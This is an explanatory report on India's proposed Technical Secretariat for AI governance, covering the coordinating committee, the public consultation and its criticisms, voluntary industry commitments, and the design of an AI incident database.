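# India's proposed Technical Secretariat for AI governance

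## Why a government panel asked for central coordination of AI policy

In January 2025, an expert panel proposed that the Indian government create a Technical Secretariat for AI governance within the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). Its staff would map AI risks across ministries and regulators, support a committee that coordinates AI policy, and run a database of AI incidents (cases in which an AI system fails or causes harm). The office would advise and coordinate, with no statutory powers of its own. In April 2026, the government instead set up an inter-ministerial body called the AI Governance and Economic Group, supported by an expert committee, according to Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

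Behind the proposal lay a practical difficulty. Many Indian authorities deal with some part of AI, and none of them deals with the whole.

### Who governs AI in India

India has no AI regulator and no law dedicated to AI. Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the non-binding framework that MeitY released in November 2025, noted "the absence of a nodal regulator for emerging technologies" and set out who does what:

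| Institution | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| MeitY | Leads on AI policy, promotes adoption and gives regulatory guidance |
| Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) | Advises the government on science and on AI strategy; regulates no one |
| Sectoral regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) for banking and SEBI for securities | Issue and enforce rules for their own industries, supervise compliance and handle grievances |
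| CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team | Receives reports of cyber incidents and works with MeitY on guidance |
| Other ministries, such as health, agriculture and education | Govern AI within their own fields |
| Bureau of Indian Standards and Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Write technical standards |
| NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank | Advises on strategy |

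The row for other ministries covers many government bodies. A March 2026 report on AI by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology has separate headings for the customs board and the ministries of home affairs, defence, power, agriculture and tourism, among others.

These bodies work with laws that Parliament mostly wrote for other purposes: the Information Technology Act, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, consumer law, the criminal codes and the statutes for each industry. In December 2025 the government still held that India did not need a "horizontal" AI law, covering all sectors, "at this stage" (Press Information Bureau, 2025). It responded to pressing concerns about deepfakes by amending the existing IT rules. Since February 2026 online platforms have had three hours to take down AI-generated content once a court or competent authority flags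 it.

That position has since shifted. In July 2026 S. Krishnan, the civil servant who heads MeitY, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The paper is late, which MeitY attributes to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), published on 6 December. The 2025 panel was designing for a country without an AI statute, and India still has none.

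### The panel

In 2023, the government formed an advisory group to develop an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework". According to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, PSA Ajay Kumar Sood chaired the group and the relevant ministries sent representatives. Academics and industry figures also took part.

A subcommittee on "AI Governance and Guidelines Development" followed on 9 November 2023. Its task was to find the gaps in India's existing rules and to recommend a comprehensive framework. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, was its chairman, and he sat on the advisory group as well. The other members included Debjani Ghosh, later a fellow at NITI Aayog, and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the software-industry think tank iSPIRT. (The trade group USISPF, in its *Briefer on MeitY's Report on AI Governance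 Guidelines* (2025), attached the November date to the advisory group; it belongs to the subcommittee.)

Official accounts disagree on who created the subcommittee. *Advisory Activities*, a page kept by Ravindran's research centre, CeRAI, says MeitY constituted it, while the *India AI Governance Guidelines* credits the PSA's group. Either way, the panel answered to both MeitY and the PSA, and it eventually proposed a design in which the PSA might chair the new committee and MeitY would house the staff.

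MeitY released the subcommittee's "Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development" for public comment on 6 January 2025.

### The case for coordination

Ravindran's subcommittee put enforcing existing laws ahead of making new rules because "regulation imposes costs on everyone", as quoted in Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*. Its gap analysis had a section on the need to enforce existing laws effectively, and it checked which statutes already covered particular harms. For deepfakes, according to USISPF's summary, it pointed to the Information Technology Act, the penal code and the law protecting children from sexual offences. The subcommittee wanted the risk of harm to be "real and specific" before anyone discussed regulating it.

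The subcommittee recommended the same order of steps for industries that already have a strong regulator. In a passage reproduced in *Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'*, by Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues, it said that an AI system used in health, banking, insurance or energy should first be subject to that sector's laws. In particular, officials should test whether the sector's rules on liability for non-compliance can handle high-risk AI, and only then ask whether the country needs a new law. The subcommittee also doubted that computing power or data size alone could separate dangerous systems from safe ones, since the risk depends on where a system is used.

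This reasoning alone would leave everything to the sectoral regulators, who best know the settings where AI is deployed. The subcommittee went further because those regulators may not fully understand the risks and may miss the possibility that risks spill over from one sector to another. This meant that high-risk uses might well appear outside the tightly regulated industries.

Suppose one company sells the same model to a bank, which uses it to screen loan applications, and to an insurer, which uses it to sort claims. The model treats people from certain districts unfairly. The RBI might notice odd refusals at the bank, and the insurance regulator might notice odd rejections at the insurer. Each would see a fault at a firm it supervises but have no reason to look for a common cause, and the company that built the model may not deal with either regulator. The subcommittee wanted the new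 committee to have visibility into AI systems from private entities that do not currently deal with any regulator.

The panel therefore called for a "whole-of-government approach", in which ministries and regulators share information and coordinate policy instead of handling AI separately. It also suggested examining a baseline framework for transparency and responsibility that would apply to all sectors.

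The argument is sensible, but in that passage the subcommittee based it on risks that "we may not fully understand" and cited no case of an AI failure spreading from one Indian sector to another. A reader who demands evidence of "real and specific" harm before regulation could demand the same before the government creates new bodies. The best reply is that coordination is far less burdensome than regulation, and that somebody has to collect evidence, as the incident database was meant to do, before anyone can say how often failures spread between sectors.

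Some critics disputed the other half of the subcommittee's reasoning, its confidence in existing law. Pandey, Sethi and Hussain (2025), writing with students at the National Law Institute University in Bhopal, objected in *Submission of Comments from Public on the Report on AI Governance Guidelines* that the subcommittee had passed over the surge of deepfakes during India's elections and had not counted the lack of a specific deepfake law as a gap. They also complained that it called for better compliance on cybersecurity without naming the legislation it meant. If they are right, better coordination among the bodies that apply these laws would not make the laws adequate. Krishnan's later change of mind lends their objection some support, though in July 2026 he still said that existing provisions had been adequate for the initial concerns about deepfakes.

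### The six recommendations

The subcommittee turned its argument into six proposals:

1. The government should establish an empowered, permanent inter-ministerial body to coordinate AI governance.
2. MeitY should set up and house a Technical Secretariat to advise that body and act as its focal point.
3. The secretariat should run an AI incident database to gather evidence of actual risks and guide the response to them.
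4. The secretariat should persuade industry to make voluntary commitments on transparency, with baseline commitments for highly capable or widely deployed systems.
5. The secretariat should examine whether technological measures can address AI risks.
6. A sub-group should work with MeitY on proposals for new digital legislation, such as the planned Digital India Act, to strengthen the legal framework, regulatory capacity and the handling of grievances.

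Four of the panel's six recommendations either create the secretariat or give it work. The first, which calls for a coordinating committee, matters most politically because without a committee to serve, the secretariat would be just another office within a single ministry.

### The Coordination Committee

The subcommittee did not settle on a name or a chair. It referred to an "Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee or Governance Group" and said the body "may be headed by the Principal Scientific Adviser" (PSA). The quoted passage does not explain why it suggested the PSA, but the choice makes some sense because the PSA has no industry to supervise and no ministry's programmes to defend.

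The Committee would have official and non-official members. The official members could come from MeitY, NITI Aayog, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the Bureau of Indian Standards and other central departments. Sectoral regulators would join them, and the subcommittee named the RBI, SEBI, the insurance and telecom regulators and the Indian Council of Medical Research. The non-official members would represent AI developers, deployers, data suppliers, the people the data describes and the people who use the results. Outside experts would attend discussions by invitation.

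The body needed to be permanent because its tasks were ongoing. According to Storyboard18, its members would meet regularly to harmonise existing efforts, issue joint guidance, strengthen laws and promote self-regulation. They would also encourage the creation of Indian datasets so that developers could test their models for bias in Indian conditions.

None of the listed tasks would let the Committee overrule a regulator. The subcommittee called the mechanism "empowered", but the tasks depend on agreement among the members. If the RBI and SEBI wanted different disclosure rules for the same kind of trading model, the Committee could convene them and propose a joint text, but could not impose it on either. This limit may have been prudent for a first attempt, since several of these regulators hold their powers under their own Acts of Parliament and would have resisted a superior. But the whole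 scheme would depend on goodwill and good information.

Dadhich and colleagues cautiously welcomed the Committee. They reasoned that lessons from one sector could help in another, and that a shared forum would make those lessons easier to pass on. But they feared the Committee might signal a premature retreat from research and regulation tailored to each sector. They also wanted it to include academia and civil society, and to invite Indian states with a record of progress in AI. The subcommittee's list of members includes only national bodies, not states.

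### The consultation

MeitY first gave the public three weeks from the release to comment, until 27 January 2025. Stakeholders asked for more time "to meaningfully engage", Nagar (2025) reported in *MeitY extends deadline for public comments*. On 24 January, news came that the ministry had moved the deadline to 27 February, which extended the comment period to a little over seven weeks. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology closes consultation* confirms both deadlines.

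How many people answered is harder to establish. Officials have given three figures:

| Date | Who gave the figure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2025 | Jitin Prasada, Minister of State, to the lower house of Parliament | More than 100 | "Suggestions" on the subcommittee's report |
| 18 September 2025 | Ashwini Vaishnaw, IT minister | Over 3,000 | "Consultations" over a long period on the whole framework |
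| November 2025 | The committee that drafted the 2025 Guidelines | More than 2,500 | "Submissions" on the subcommittee's report |

Vaishnaw's number is the easiest to rule out as a count of written responses. He gave it while thanking the PSA for extensive work on "an entire framework", in remarks carried by The Week's *India's AI safety push* (2025). He did not define a consultation, and the term could include meetings as well as letters.

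The gap between 100 and 2,500 is odder because both figures describe the same consultation. Late submissions probably don't explain it, since Prasada spoke almost three weeks after the deadline and told the house that the consultation was complete, according to Storyboard18's *Public consultation on AI governance guidelines development completed*. Prasada may have been counting documents, and the drafting committee individual comments. The submission by Pandey and colleagues alone contains at least a dozen separate comments, so ten documents like it would yield more than 100. This is a guess, and the committee's wording is evidence against it, since it wrote of submissions "received from" government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. Neither figure came with a breakdown by sender. The official total is 2,500, but nobody outside the government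 can verify it.

MeitY does not appear to have published the responses, though doing so would have settled the question. Outsiders can read only those that respondents put online themselves, including the Bhopal submission, the one by Dadhich and colleagues, and the comments of the Centre for Internet & Society, a research organisation that called the subcommittee's work "a welcome step".

In July 2025 MeitY formed a second committee to review the feedback and write the final guidelines. Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official in charge of IndiaAI, told the Press Information Bureau (2025) that the feedback showed "strong engagement across sectors". Ravindran chaired this committee too, and Ghosh and Sharma were again members, so three people who wrote the draft helped judge the public's objections to it. The overlap gave the work continuity, but it also made the missing submissions matter more,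 because readers cannot compare the public's requests with the committee's changes.

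## What the Technical Secretariat was meant to do, and the objections to it

The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry association and think tank, gave early support to the plan to set up the Technical Secretariat at MeitY, according to its *Summary*. The Centre for Internet & Society (CIS) and the Internet Governance Project (2025), an academic research group, accepted the plan with conditions. Most of the argument was about who would staff the office, whom they would answer to, and how much they could do without legal powers.

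### Staff and legal status

In a passage that Dadhich and colleagues reproduced, the subcommittee suggested that MeitY should staff the secretariat with its own officials, lateral hires (outsiders who join the civil service mid-career), young professionals and consultants. They would be joined by experts from universities and industry, and by officers on deputation (temporary postings) from the departments and regulators on the Coordination Committee. The subcommittee left the detailed structure and terms of reference to an "AI Sub-Group" that MeitY might form.

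The deputed officers matter most to the design. An officer on loan from the RBI knows how banks work and whom to call at the RBI with questions. USISPF thought the outside recruits were necessary because the IT ministry lacked the capacity for the task.

CIS reported that the subcommittee did not give the secretariat a statutory basis because doing so, for it or for the Committee, would first require significant analysis of gaps, requirements and possible unintended outcomes. According to Board Stewardship's *MeitY To House AI Technical Secretariat As Part Of New Governance Plan*, sources told The Economic Times that the secretariat replaced earlier proposals for a statutory AI regulator.

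Starting without a statutory body makes sense, because Parliament would have to fix such a body's powers before anyone had mapped the gaps they should fill. But a ministry that can create an office by order can also shrink or close it by order, and no company or regulator would have to respond to its requests. CIS called the subcommittee's considerations valid but still wanted adequate checks and balances. A fixed date for reviewing the decision would have been an easy check to add.

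### Mapping AI use and finding the gaps

The secretariat's first task was to build a "systems-level understanding" of AI in India. Its staff would have to record who develops each kind of system, who supplies the data, who deploys the system and whom it affects. CIS pointed out that one organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a government body may supply the data, develop the model, deploy it and use the results. A record that gave each organisation a single role would hide cases like this, where nobody outside the organisation checks the work.

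Using the map, the staff could assess risks that cross from one industry to another. Several respondents wanted them to rank those risks. Dadhich and colleagues pointed to the EU's AI Act, which has four levels from minimal to unacceptable risk, and DSCI also wanted stricter oversight for high-risk uses. The EU's levels depend largely on use, and AI in education, healthcare or finance can count as high-risk, so the subcommittee's doubts about sorting systems by computing power are not a reason to reject them. Dadhich and colleagues also warned that without such levels, chatbots might face rules as strict as those for biometric surveillance. This warning is less convincing, since the commitments the subcommittee wanted from industry were voluntary.

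Ravindran's centre, CeRAI, has argued that any risk classification should draw on data, case studies and incidents from India. The secretariat would have been a natural place to collect them.

To find regulatory gaps, the staff would compare the map with the law, asking for each use of AI which statute applies, which body enforces it and whether that body has the skills to do so. CIS wanted the comparison to cover state as well as central rules. It noted that many laws and guidelines apply at different stages of healthcare, and that some duplicate others or take no account of them. The secretariat could report these problems to the Committee, but only the responsible ministries, regulators and legislatures could fix them.

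The office would also develop metrics and protocols for holding AI systems to account. The Internet Governance Project objected that global bodies had already developed such metrics and said MeitY should use them. DSCI asked for safety benchmarks specific to India that reflect the country's many languages and the needs of particular industries. The two requests are compatible if the staff keep the method of a foreign test and replace its contents. For instance, they could keep the scoring rules of a test that counts harmful answers to English questions, but write new questions in Tamil or Marathi.

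It is harder to say how far the same metrics can apply across industries. CIS observed that credit scoring and disease diagnosis both use predictive AI but cause different kinds of harm, so each needs its own test parameters. The secretariat might set a common procedure, such as comparing error rates between groups of people, and let the health and banking authorities decide how much error to tolerate.

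### Voluntary commitments from industry

The subcommittee wanted companies to promise more openness, and it planned to begin with what they already publish. This includes transparency reports and model cards, which are short documents describing a model's purpose and limits. Regulators and departments would lead technical workshops with industry, and companies would then commit to measures that they found meaningful and workable. The secretariat was to assist by bringing "cross sectoral expertise and a baseline maturity" to the promises. CIS and Access Now (2025), a digital-rights organisation, mentioned these measures among others:

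- regular transparency reports from developers and deployers
- disclosure of what a system is for
- tests of data quality
- security and vulnerability assessments, which can include red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
- peer review by third parties

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, Adobe and IBM, warned that broad voluntary commitments without clearly defined responsibilities could lead to regulatory ambiguity (Sur, 2025, *BSA Supports Risk-Based Framework, Raises Concerns About Broad Voluntary Commitments*). The worry is reasonable, because if a software company and its client both promise "data quality", each may assume that the other is checking the data. The secretariat could have fixed this by writing model commitments that assign each test to the developer or the deployer.

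Dadhich and colleagues warned that companies may struggle to keep promises of transparency because nobody fully understands the workings of many AI models. That would be a serious problem for a promise to explain every decision, but it matters much less for the measures listed above, because a company can publish its test results and its model's purpose without knowing why the model gave a particular answer. DSCI was concerned about trade secrets and suggested giving users simple information, such as a label on AI-generated content, and giving regulators structured documentation.

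A bigger weakness is that careful companies are the most likely to sign. A commentator in Inc42's *How MeitY's Draft AI Guidelines Ensure A Transparent Route Towards Accountable Innovation* said the recommendations largely matched what companies that prioritise safety and transparency already do. The commitments would change little for those companies, and others could decline to sign. CeRAI has proposed financial, regulatory, technical and reputational incentives to strengthen voluntary compliance. The secretariat on its own could offer mainly reputational incentives, such as a published list of signatories. MeitY had more to offer because it runs the IndiaAI Mission, which covers computing capacity and finance for start-ups.

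CIS wanted audits as well as peer review. In its early 2024 survey, 77% of healthcare institutions and 64% of technology companies said they audited or evaluated their data privacy and security measures. This suggests that audits would be familiar, at least to companies in health AI. But a data security audit can miss a model that treats patients unfairly, so the figures are weak evidence about the kind of audit the secretariat would most need.

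The subcommittee also meant the transparency commitments to apply to government, including bodies such as law enforcement, and CIS praised it for this. Access Now asked that the commitments be mandatory for government bodies. This request is practical because the government can instruct its own departments without waiting for a new AI law. Access Now also wanted industry groups to consult widely while drafting their commitments, since outsiders may know of risks that the companies have overlooked.

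### Watermarks and digital identities

Another task was to examine whether technology could reduce the risks. Watermarking, for instance, places a signal in an AI-generated image or recording so that software can later recognise it. More ambitiously, the subcommittee suggested that each participant in the AI supply chain could receive a unique and permanent identity, similar to the "consent artefacts" MeitY had earlier proposed as digital records of a person's permission to share data. Records of participants' activities would show who did what, and contracts would spread liability along the chain, so that every company had a reason to watch its suppliers.

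Dadhich and colleagues replied that consent artefacts were not designed for this purpose, and they feared harm to India's existing data privacy and security arrangements. Access Now objected to a related measure, tracing messages back to their senders. On end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and recipient can read a message, traceability would force the provider to rebuild the system and give up the privacy that people use it for. CIS pointed to a blockchain land-records programme in Andhra Pradesh that had some success but also weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people.

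These are good reasons for caution about particular tools, though the subcommittee had only asked the secretariat to examine the tools. The Internet Governance Project made a more general criticism, doubting that watermarks, platform labels and fact-checking tools could deal with bias, misuse and gaps in accountability. For example, a watermark can help a viewer spot a fake video, but it wouldn't help someone whose loan application was wrongly rejected by a bank's software.

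### An illustrative case: one credit model, two regulators

Consider again the company that sells one model to both a bank and an insurer, and suppose that the model produces credit scores. The details and numbers here are invented. The model lowers a person's score for each recent change of address. Seasonal migrant workers move several times a year, so they score badly even when they have always repaid their debts. The bank uses the scores to approve small loans, and the insurer uses them to decide who may pay premiums in monthly instalments. Among people with clean repayment records, the results are as follows:

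| Decision | Settled applicants accepted | Migrant workers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bank loan | 70% | 40% |
| Insurance instalments | 90% | 60% |

The RBI could find the gap at the bank, but only if it asked for results broken down by migrant status. The bank might reply that migrants are hard to trace after a default. The insurance regulator could find the gap at the insurer, which might reply that migrants let their policies lapse. Either reply would sound plausible to someone looking at only one firm.

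The secretariat could connect the two cases. Its map would show that both firms buy from the same company, and the officers on deputation from the two regulators could notice that the same people lose out at both firms. Technical staff could then propose a simple test, changing only the address history on an application to see whether the score falls. If it does, the address rule is at least part of the cause. The secretariat could warn other regulators whose firms use the model and draft joint guidance for the Committee to issue.

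All of this depends on cooperation. Regulators often keep what they learn from inspections confidential, so the deputed officers might not be free to share it with each other. The company could refuse to run the test. The secretariat could not order the company to repair the model, order the bank or insurer to stop using it, or award the workers compensation. The RBI and the insurance regulator could act against the firms they supervise, but the secretariat could not make them do so.

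Contracts would not fill this gap, although two respondents relied on them. Dadhich and colleagues wanted contracts to govern liability for AI that one business sells to another, arguing that most such systems do not routinely process personal data. The Internet Governance Project expected buyers and sellers to negotiate many questions of liability. But the credit model scores individuals, even though one business sells it to another. A contract might let the bank recover its losses from the seller, but the migrant workers would not be parties to it.

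### Independence from the ministry and from industry

CIS accepted placing the secretariat in MeitY only if safeguards let its officials make decisions independently. MeitY both promotes AI and guides its regulation, and it funds some AI work through the IndiaAI Mission. If the secretariat's staff found a serious fault in a model the Mission had helped fund, reporting it would embarrass their own ministry. Officers deputed from regulators might find this easier because their careers lie elsewhere, though they would have loyalties to those regulators.

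Much depends on whether the Secretariat's findings go straight to the Committee, which the PSA might chair, or pass through MeitY first. Dadhich and colleagues noted that the relationship between the Committee and the Secretariat needed more explanation. The terms of reference would have mattered more here than where the Secretariat was housed.

CIS suggested capping industry experts' share of the staff and requiring them to disclose their affiliations in full. Disclosure takes little effort and is hard to argue against. A cap is less precise, because it would have to define who counts. A consultant with AI companies among their clients, or a lateral hire who plans to return to one, could fall outside a limit on "industry representatives" and still have much the same interests. A cap could also keep out people with skills that the ministry lacks. CIS wanted members of civil society in the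 secretariat too. Seats for end users on the Committee would not be a substitute, because the staff would choose which problems to study before the Committee met.

Dadhich and colleagues feared regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the interests it should oversee. They thought a secretariat under MeitY might favour projects run by the government or large technology companies over those of smaller firms. An advisory office has no licences to grant or fines to waive, so companies have less to gain from capturing it than from capturing a regulator. Still, a company could gain a lot if the staff adopted a benchmark that suited its product. Nasscom, the trade body for India's technology industry, later described the 2025 Guidelines as putting into practice a model that industry had "consistently proposed", according to Rediff's *Nasscom*. This doesn't prove capture, since the industry's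 advice may simply have been good, but it shows why outsiders would want to know whom the experts had worked for.

The critics' worry about leniency towards government AI has a firmer basis. They noted that the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in some cases lets a government body reuse personal data that people gave to another part of the state to obtain a benefit or certificate. They argued that private companies face strict duties while government projects enjoy vague exemptions, and that the Act provides no independent review of state surveillance requests. With less scrutiny, public projects might advance faster and so win still more official favour. The subcommittee's call for openness from government partly answered this worry, but a secretariat inside a ministry would have been in a weak position to press the police for it.

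As a remedy, Dadhich and colleagues proposed that an independent body oversee the secretariat, with members from academia, civil society, industry and the legislature. This body could be useful even without statutory powers if it could read the secretariat's findings and publish its own opinion of them. They also suggested exploring whether the secretariat should become India's main setter of AI standards. That suggestion fits badly with their fear that the secretariat would clash with existing authorities, since some of those authorities already write standards. Regulators were more likely to ignore the secretariat than to clash with it, because the subcommittee's design gave it little chance of winning a dispute. A bank that received conflicting advice from the secretariat and the RBI, for example, would follow the RBI.

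The Internet Governance Project also asked for "appropriate checks and balances" but did not specify any. The Wire reported that the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, later made a similar complaint about the bodies in the 2025 Guidelines, objecting that they would all be administratively tied to MeitY and have no independent statutory mandate.

### Whether AI needs its own governance at all

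The Internet Governance Project argued that "AI" is a marketing term for machine-learning applications that have been in use for 30 years, and that governing AI amounts to governing all digital technology. It wanted existing authorities to judge each product by the damage it could do. For example, a diagnostic program might go through reviews like those for prescription drugs, and navigation software through reviews like those for aircraft. It also pointed out that sex discrimination is already illegal in India, whether or not a computer makes the decision.

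The credit example partly supports this objection. A simple points system that penalised changes of address would exclude the same workers, and the two regulators would have the same trouble spotting it. But the objection applies more to special rules for AI than to an office that connects regulators. The Internet Governance Project itself called the Committee a good approach in principle, because it would help authorities reach a common understanding of cross-cutting issues. The secretariat could have answered the objection by studying any automated system that several industries share, whether or not it is called AI.

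CIS doubted the plan because it thought the whole-of-government approach assumed that coordination inside government was enough to manage AI risks. Its healthcare research had found significant gaps in shared knowledge about what data developers use, where they build their models and which partnerships they form. Ministries could not fill such gaps by sharing information if none of them had it. To learn about private systems, the secretariat would have relied on what companies chose to disclose and what regulators could obtain from the firms they supervise, so a developer with no regulator could have declined to provide information.

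## The AI incident database

The secretariat could only assess risks it knew about, so the subcommittee wanted it to keep a database of AI failures in India. NITI Aayog had made a similar recommendation in 2021. The subcommittee also seems to have drawn on a foreign model, the AI Incident Database, a public collection that Sean McGregor began work on in 2018. The subcommittee asked for "a repository of problems experienced in the real world", a phrase that also appears on that database's website.

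### What counted as an incident

The subcommittee began with cyber incidents, which Indian organisations already report to CERT-In. It then added other "adverse or dangerous" outcomes of using AI that can disadvantage or harm individuals, businesses and societies. Its examples were:

- malfunctions and system failures
- unauthorised or discriminatory outcomes
- unforeseeable outcomes and unexpected emergent behaviour
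- privacy violations
- physical safety problems

Most cyber incidents involve an attack, a breach or a disrupted service, but an AI system can harm people while working just as its developer built it. If a recruitment tool ranks women below equally qualified men, no security breach has occurred and CERT-In has no reason to hear about it. India's telecom, cybersecurity and data protection rules focus on attacks and breaches, so they can miss bias or a gradual loss of accuracy.

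However, the list is broad and sets no threshold of severity. "Unforeseeable outcomes" could describe many ordinary chatbot replies. If a transcription program at a public hospital got a drug's name wrong and a nurse corrected it before the patient took anything, the hospital could not tell from the list whether to report the error.

### From report to lesson

In a passage that Dadhich and colleagues reproduced, the subcommittee wrote that in its early stages the database "should receive" reports from public-sector organisations that deploy AI, either directly or in partnership with private companies. For example, if a pension office bought software to find duplicate claims, and the software wrongly stopped payments to people who share a name and a year of birth, the office would file the report. Private entities would be encouraged to report voluntarily.

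The phrase "should receive" describes what the database ought to contain and puts no legal duty on any office, although some press coverage said that public bodies would have to report. Still, the subcommittee used the word "voluntarily" only for private entities, so it probably expected more of public ones. A ministry could have turned that expectation into an order to its own offices.

The reporting protocols were to ensure confidentiality and focus on reducing harm, "not fault finding". The subcommittee recommended that the secretariat "establish, house, and operate" the database, but also suggested examining whether CERT-In could maintain it under the secretariat's guidance.

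Finally, the lessons were to "flow back into the ecosystem". In the pension case, the staff might remove the office's name and warn others using the same software to check a second identifier before stopping a payment. The developer could use the same information to correct its matching rule. The pensioners would still need a complaints procedure or a court to recover their money.

### Why it was not to be an enforcement tool

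The people who know most about a failure are often responsible for it, and they have good reason to keep quiet if reporting it could lead to a fine. The subcommittee therefore wrote that the database "should not be started as an enforcement tool" and should not aim to penalise people who report.

Aviation is the usual precedent for an AI incident database. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) credited a drastic fall in aviation accidents to systematically collecting and analysing incidents. But airlines are legally required to report accidents, and official investigators examine them. Agarwal and Nene also noted that many countries have regulations supporting the reporting of cybersecurity incidents. Reports to an advisory office would have been voluntary, with no similar regulations or investigators to support them.

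The promise to those who report also had a limit, because the subcommittee assumed that the law would deal with unlawful activity. A bank that reported a discriminatory credit model might therefore still face action from the RBI. It is unclear from the passage whether the RBI could read the bank's report. One solution would be to require regulators to gather their own evidence, which would protect reporting without excusing the discrimination.

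Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, said that high-risk and frontier AI needs an independent regulator with the power to "investigate incidents, order fixes" and delay unsafe releases, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). India could have both such a regulator and confidential incident reporting, as long as a separate body kept the reports.

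### Objections from the consultation

CIS objected that the database would record harm after it occurs, whereas a risk assessment takes place before anyone uses the system. This is true of any incident database, and the records cannot protect the first people harmed. But records of past failures are some of the best material for assessing new systems. An office considering buying the pension software could look up what went wrong elsewhere and test for it.

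CIS also suggested starting the database with risks that academics, civil society and international organisations have already identified. These would be better in a separate list, because the subcommittee wanted to use the database to learn the "actual incidence" of AI risks, and staff could not count how often failures happen if they mixed potential harms with real ones.

CIS was also concerned that public bodies often deploy systems that others developed, and may know little about how they work. An office can still report that its software stopped 300 pensions by mistake, and the supplier can explain the cause later. Failures that the office never notices are harder to deal with. Discrimination, for example, may be visible only when someone compares thousands of decisions. Purchase contracts could help by requiring suppliers to disclose faults they find, including faults at other customers.

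Dadhich and colleagues wanted clear definitions, categories of incident, a point of contact and standard operating procedures. They pointed out that companies did not know the consequences of reporting late or not at all. They feared over-reporting as well as under-reporting, and suggested colour codes for the threat and urgency of each incident, with priority for high-risk sectors. CIS similarly asked for a definition of AI risk, since a company can lose clients because of an AI system and a person can lose health insurance because of a biased one. The subcommittee had left the protocols for later, and its list of examples was enough for a proposal, though not enough to open the database.

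Dadhich and colleagues also worried about duplication, because companies already report many such incidents to cybersecurity or financial authorities. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* note that CERT-In requires organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. A second form would add to a company's work during an emergency. Cyber and AI incident reporting could share one form, with extra questions about AI that the company answers later. This would be easiest to arrange if CERT-In kept the database.

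The database would overlap less with existing public databases. The OECD's monitor finds incidents in international news, using a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It cannot find failures that no journalist covered, and a few hundred stopped pensions in one district might never make the news. Reports from the offices themselves would cover such failures.

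Finally, CIS wanted the database open to research institutions and civil society, as the OECD's monitor is. This partly conflicts with the promise of confidentiality. The keeper could publish anonymised summaries and keep the original reports closed, although a summary may still identify an organisation if few others use that kind of system. Without outside access, nobody could check whether the secretariat had drawn the right lessons.

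### Later designs

The telecom sector was early to work on the missing definitions. *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* (Grover, 2025) described a draft standard from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) for recording and classifying AI failures. Each report would give the AI application, cause, location, affected sector and severity of harm, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*. TEC planned to apply the standard first to telecom and digital infrastructure, then to other sectors.

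In August 2025, a committee set up by the RBI published FREE-AI, its framework for AI in finance. The committee recommended a tiered system for reporting AI failures, including bias and gaps in explainability. It shared some of the subcommittee's reluctance to punish and called for a "tolerant" stance towards first-time or one-off errors.

A much stricter plan came from Ravindran's own research centre. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) proposed an independent ombudsman, partly because India has no agency like CERT-In for AI incidents. The ombudsman would supervise a federated database, in which a national system draws on local or sectoral ones. Software would collect Indian cases from news articles, legal documents and existing databases, and citizens could also file reports. The ombudsman would audit the database regularly and keep a register of the AI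 systems that government uses.

Raju and Ravindran also wanted compulsory reporting for high-risk public systems and for organisations that use AI in their daily operations. After an incident, sectoral regulators might fine those responsible or take the system out of service. These proposals differ greatly from the plan of Ravindran's subcommittee.

Ravindran's second committee, which wrote the 2025 Guidelines, cited the paper before publication and recommended a federated database the following month, but without the ombudsman or the compulsory reporting:

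| Design | Who keeps the database | Who reports | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee, January 2025 | The secretariat, or possibly CERT-In under its guidance | Public bodies first; private entities voluntarily | No penalty for reporting; existing law still applies |
| Raju and Ravindran, October 2025 | An independent ombudsman, with local databases | Compulsory for high-risk public systems and organisations using AI in daily work; others may report | Regulators may impose fines or shut systems down |
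| *India AI Governance Guidelines*, November 2025 | No named operator; regulators or authorised bodies may keep local databases | Encouraged for organisations, regulators and individuals | Reporting "without the threat of penalties" |

The local databases would have to follow a standard format. This sensibly addresses the worry about duplication, because a bank could report once to the RBI and the national system could collect the record from there. The committee also kept the database separate from the grievance procedures it wanted organisations to set up for people harmed by AI.

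The committee defined "incident" inconsistently. Its main text used the OECD's definition, under which an incident directly or indirectly leads to a specific harm, but in its glossary an incident only has to be "potentially causing harm". The hospital's drug-name error would count as an incident only under the glossary's definition. Raju and Ravindran avoided this problem by using a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to harm. The glossary's broader definition would be better for learning, since near misses can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone, but it would bring in many more reports.

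The 2025 Guidelines also called for incident databases to include classified intelligence on AI-enabled disinformation and cyberattacks, and suggested that law enforcement agencies help work out how to use incident reports to assess risks to sensitive sectors. Both ideas could discourage reporting. A company may trust a promise of no penalties less if it thinks the police will see its report. Classified entries would also make it harder to open the database to researchers. Storing intelligence separately would largely solve these problems.

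### Is there a database yet?

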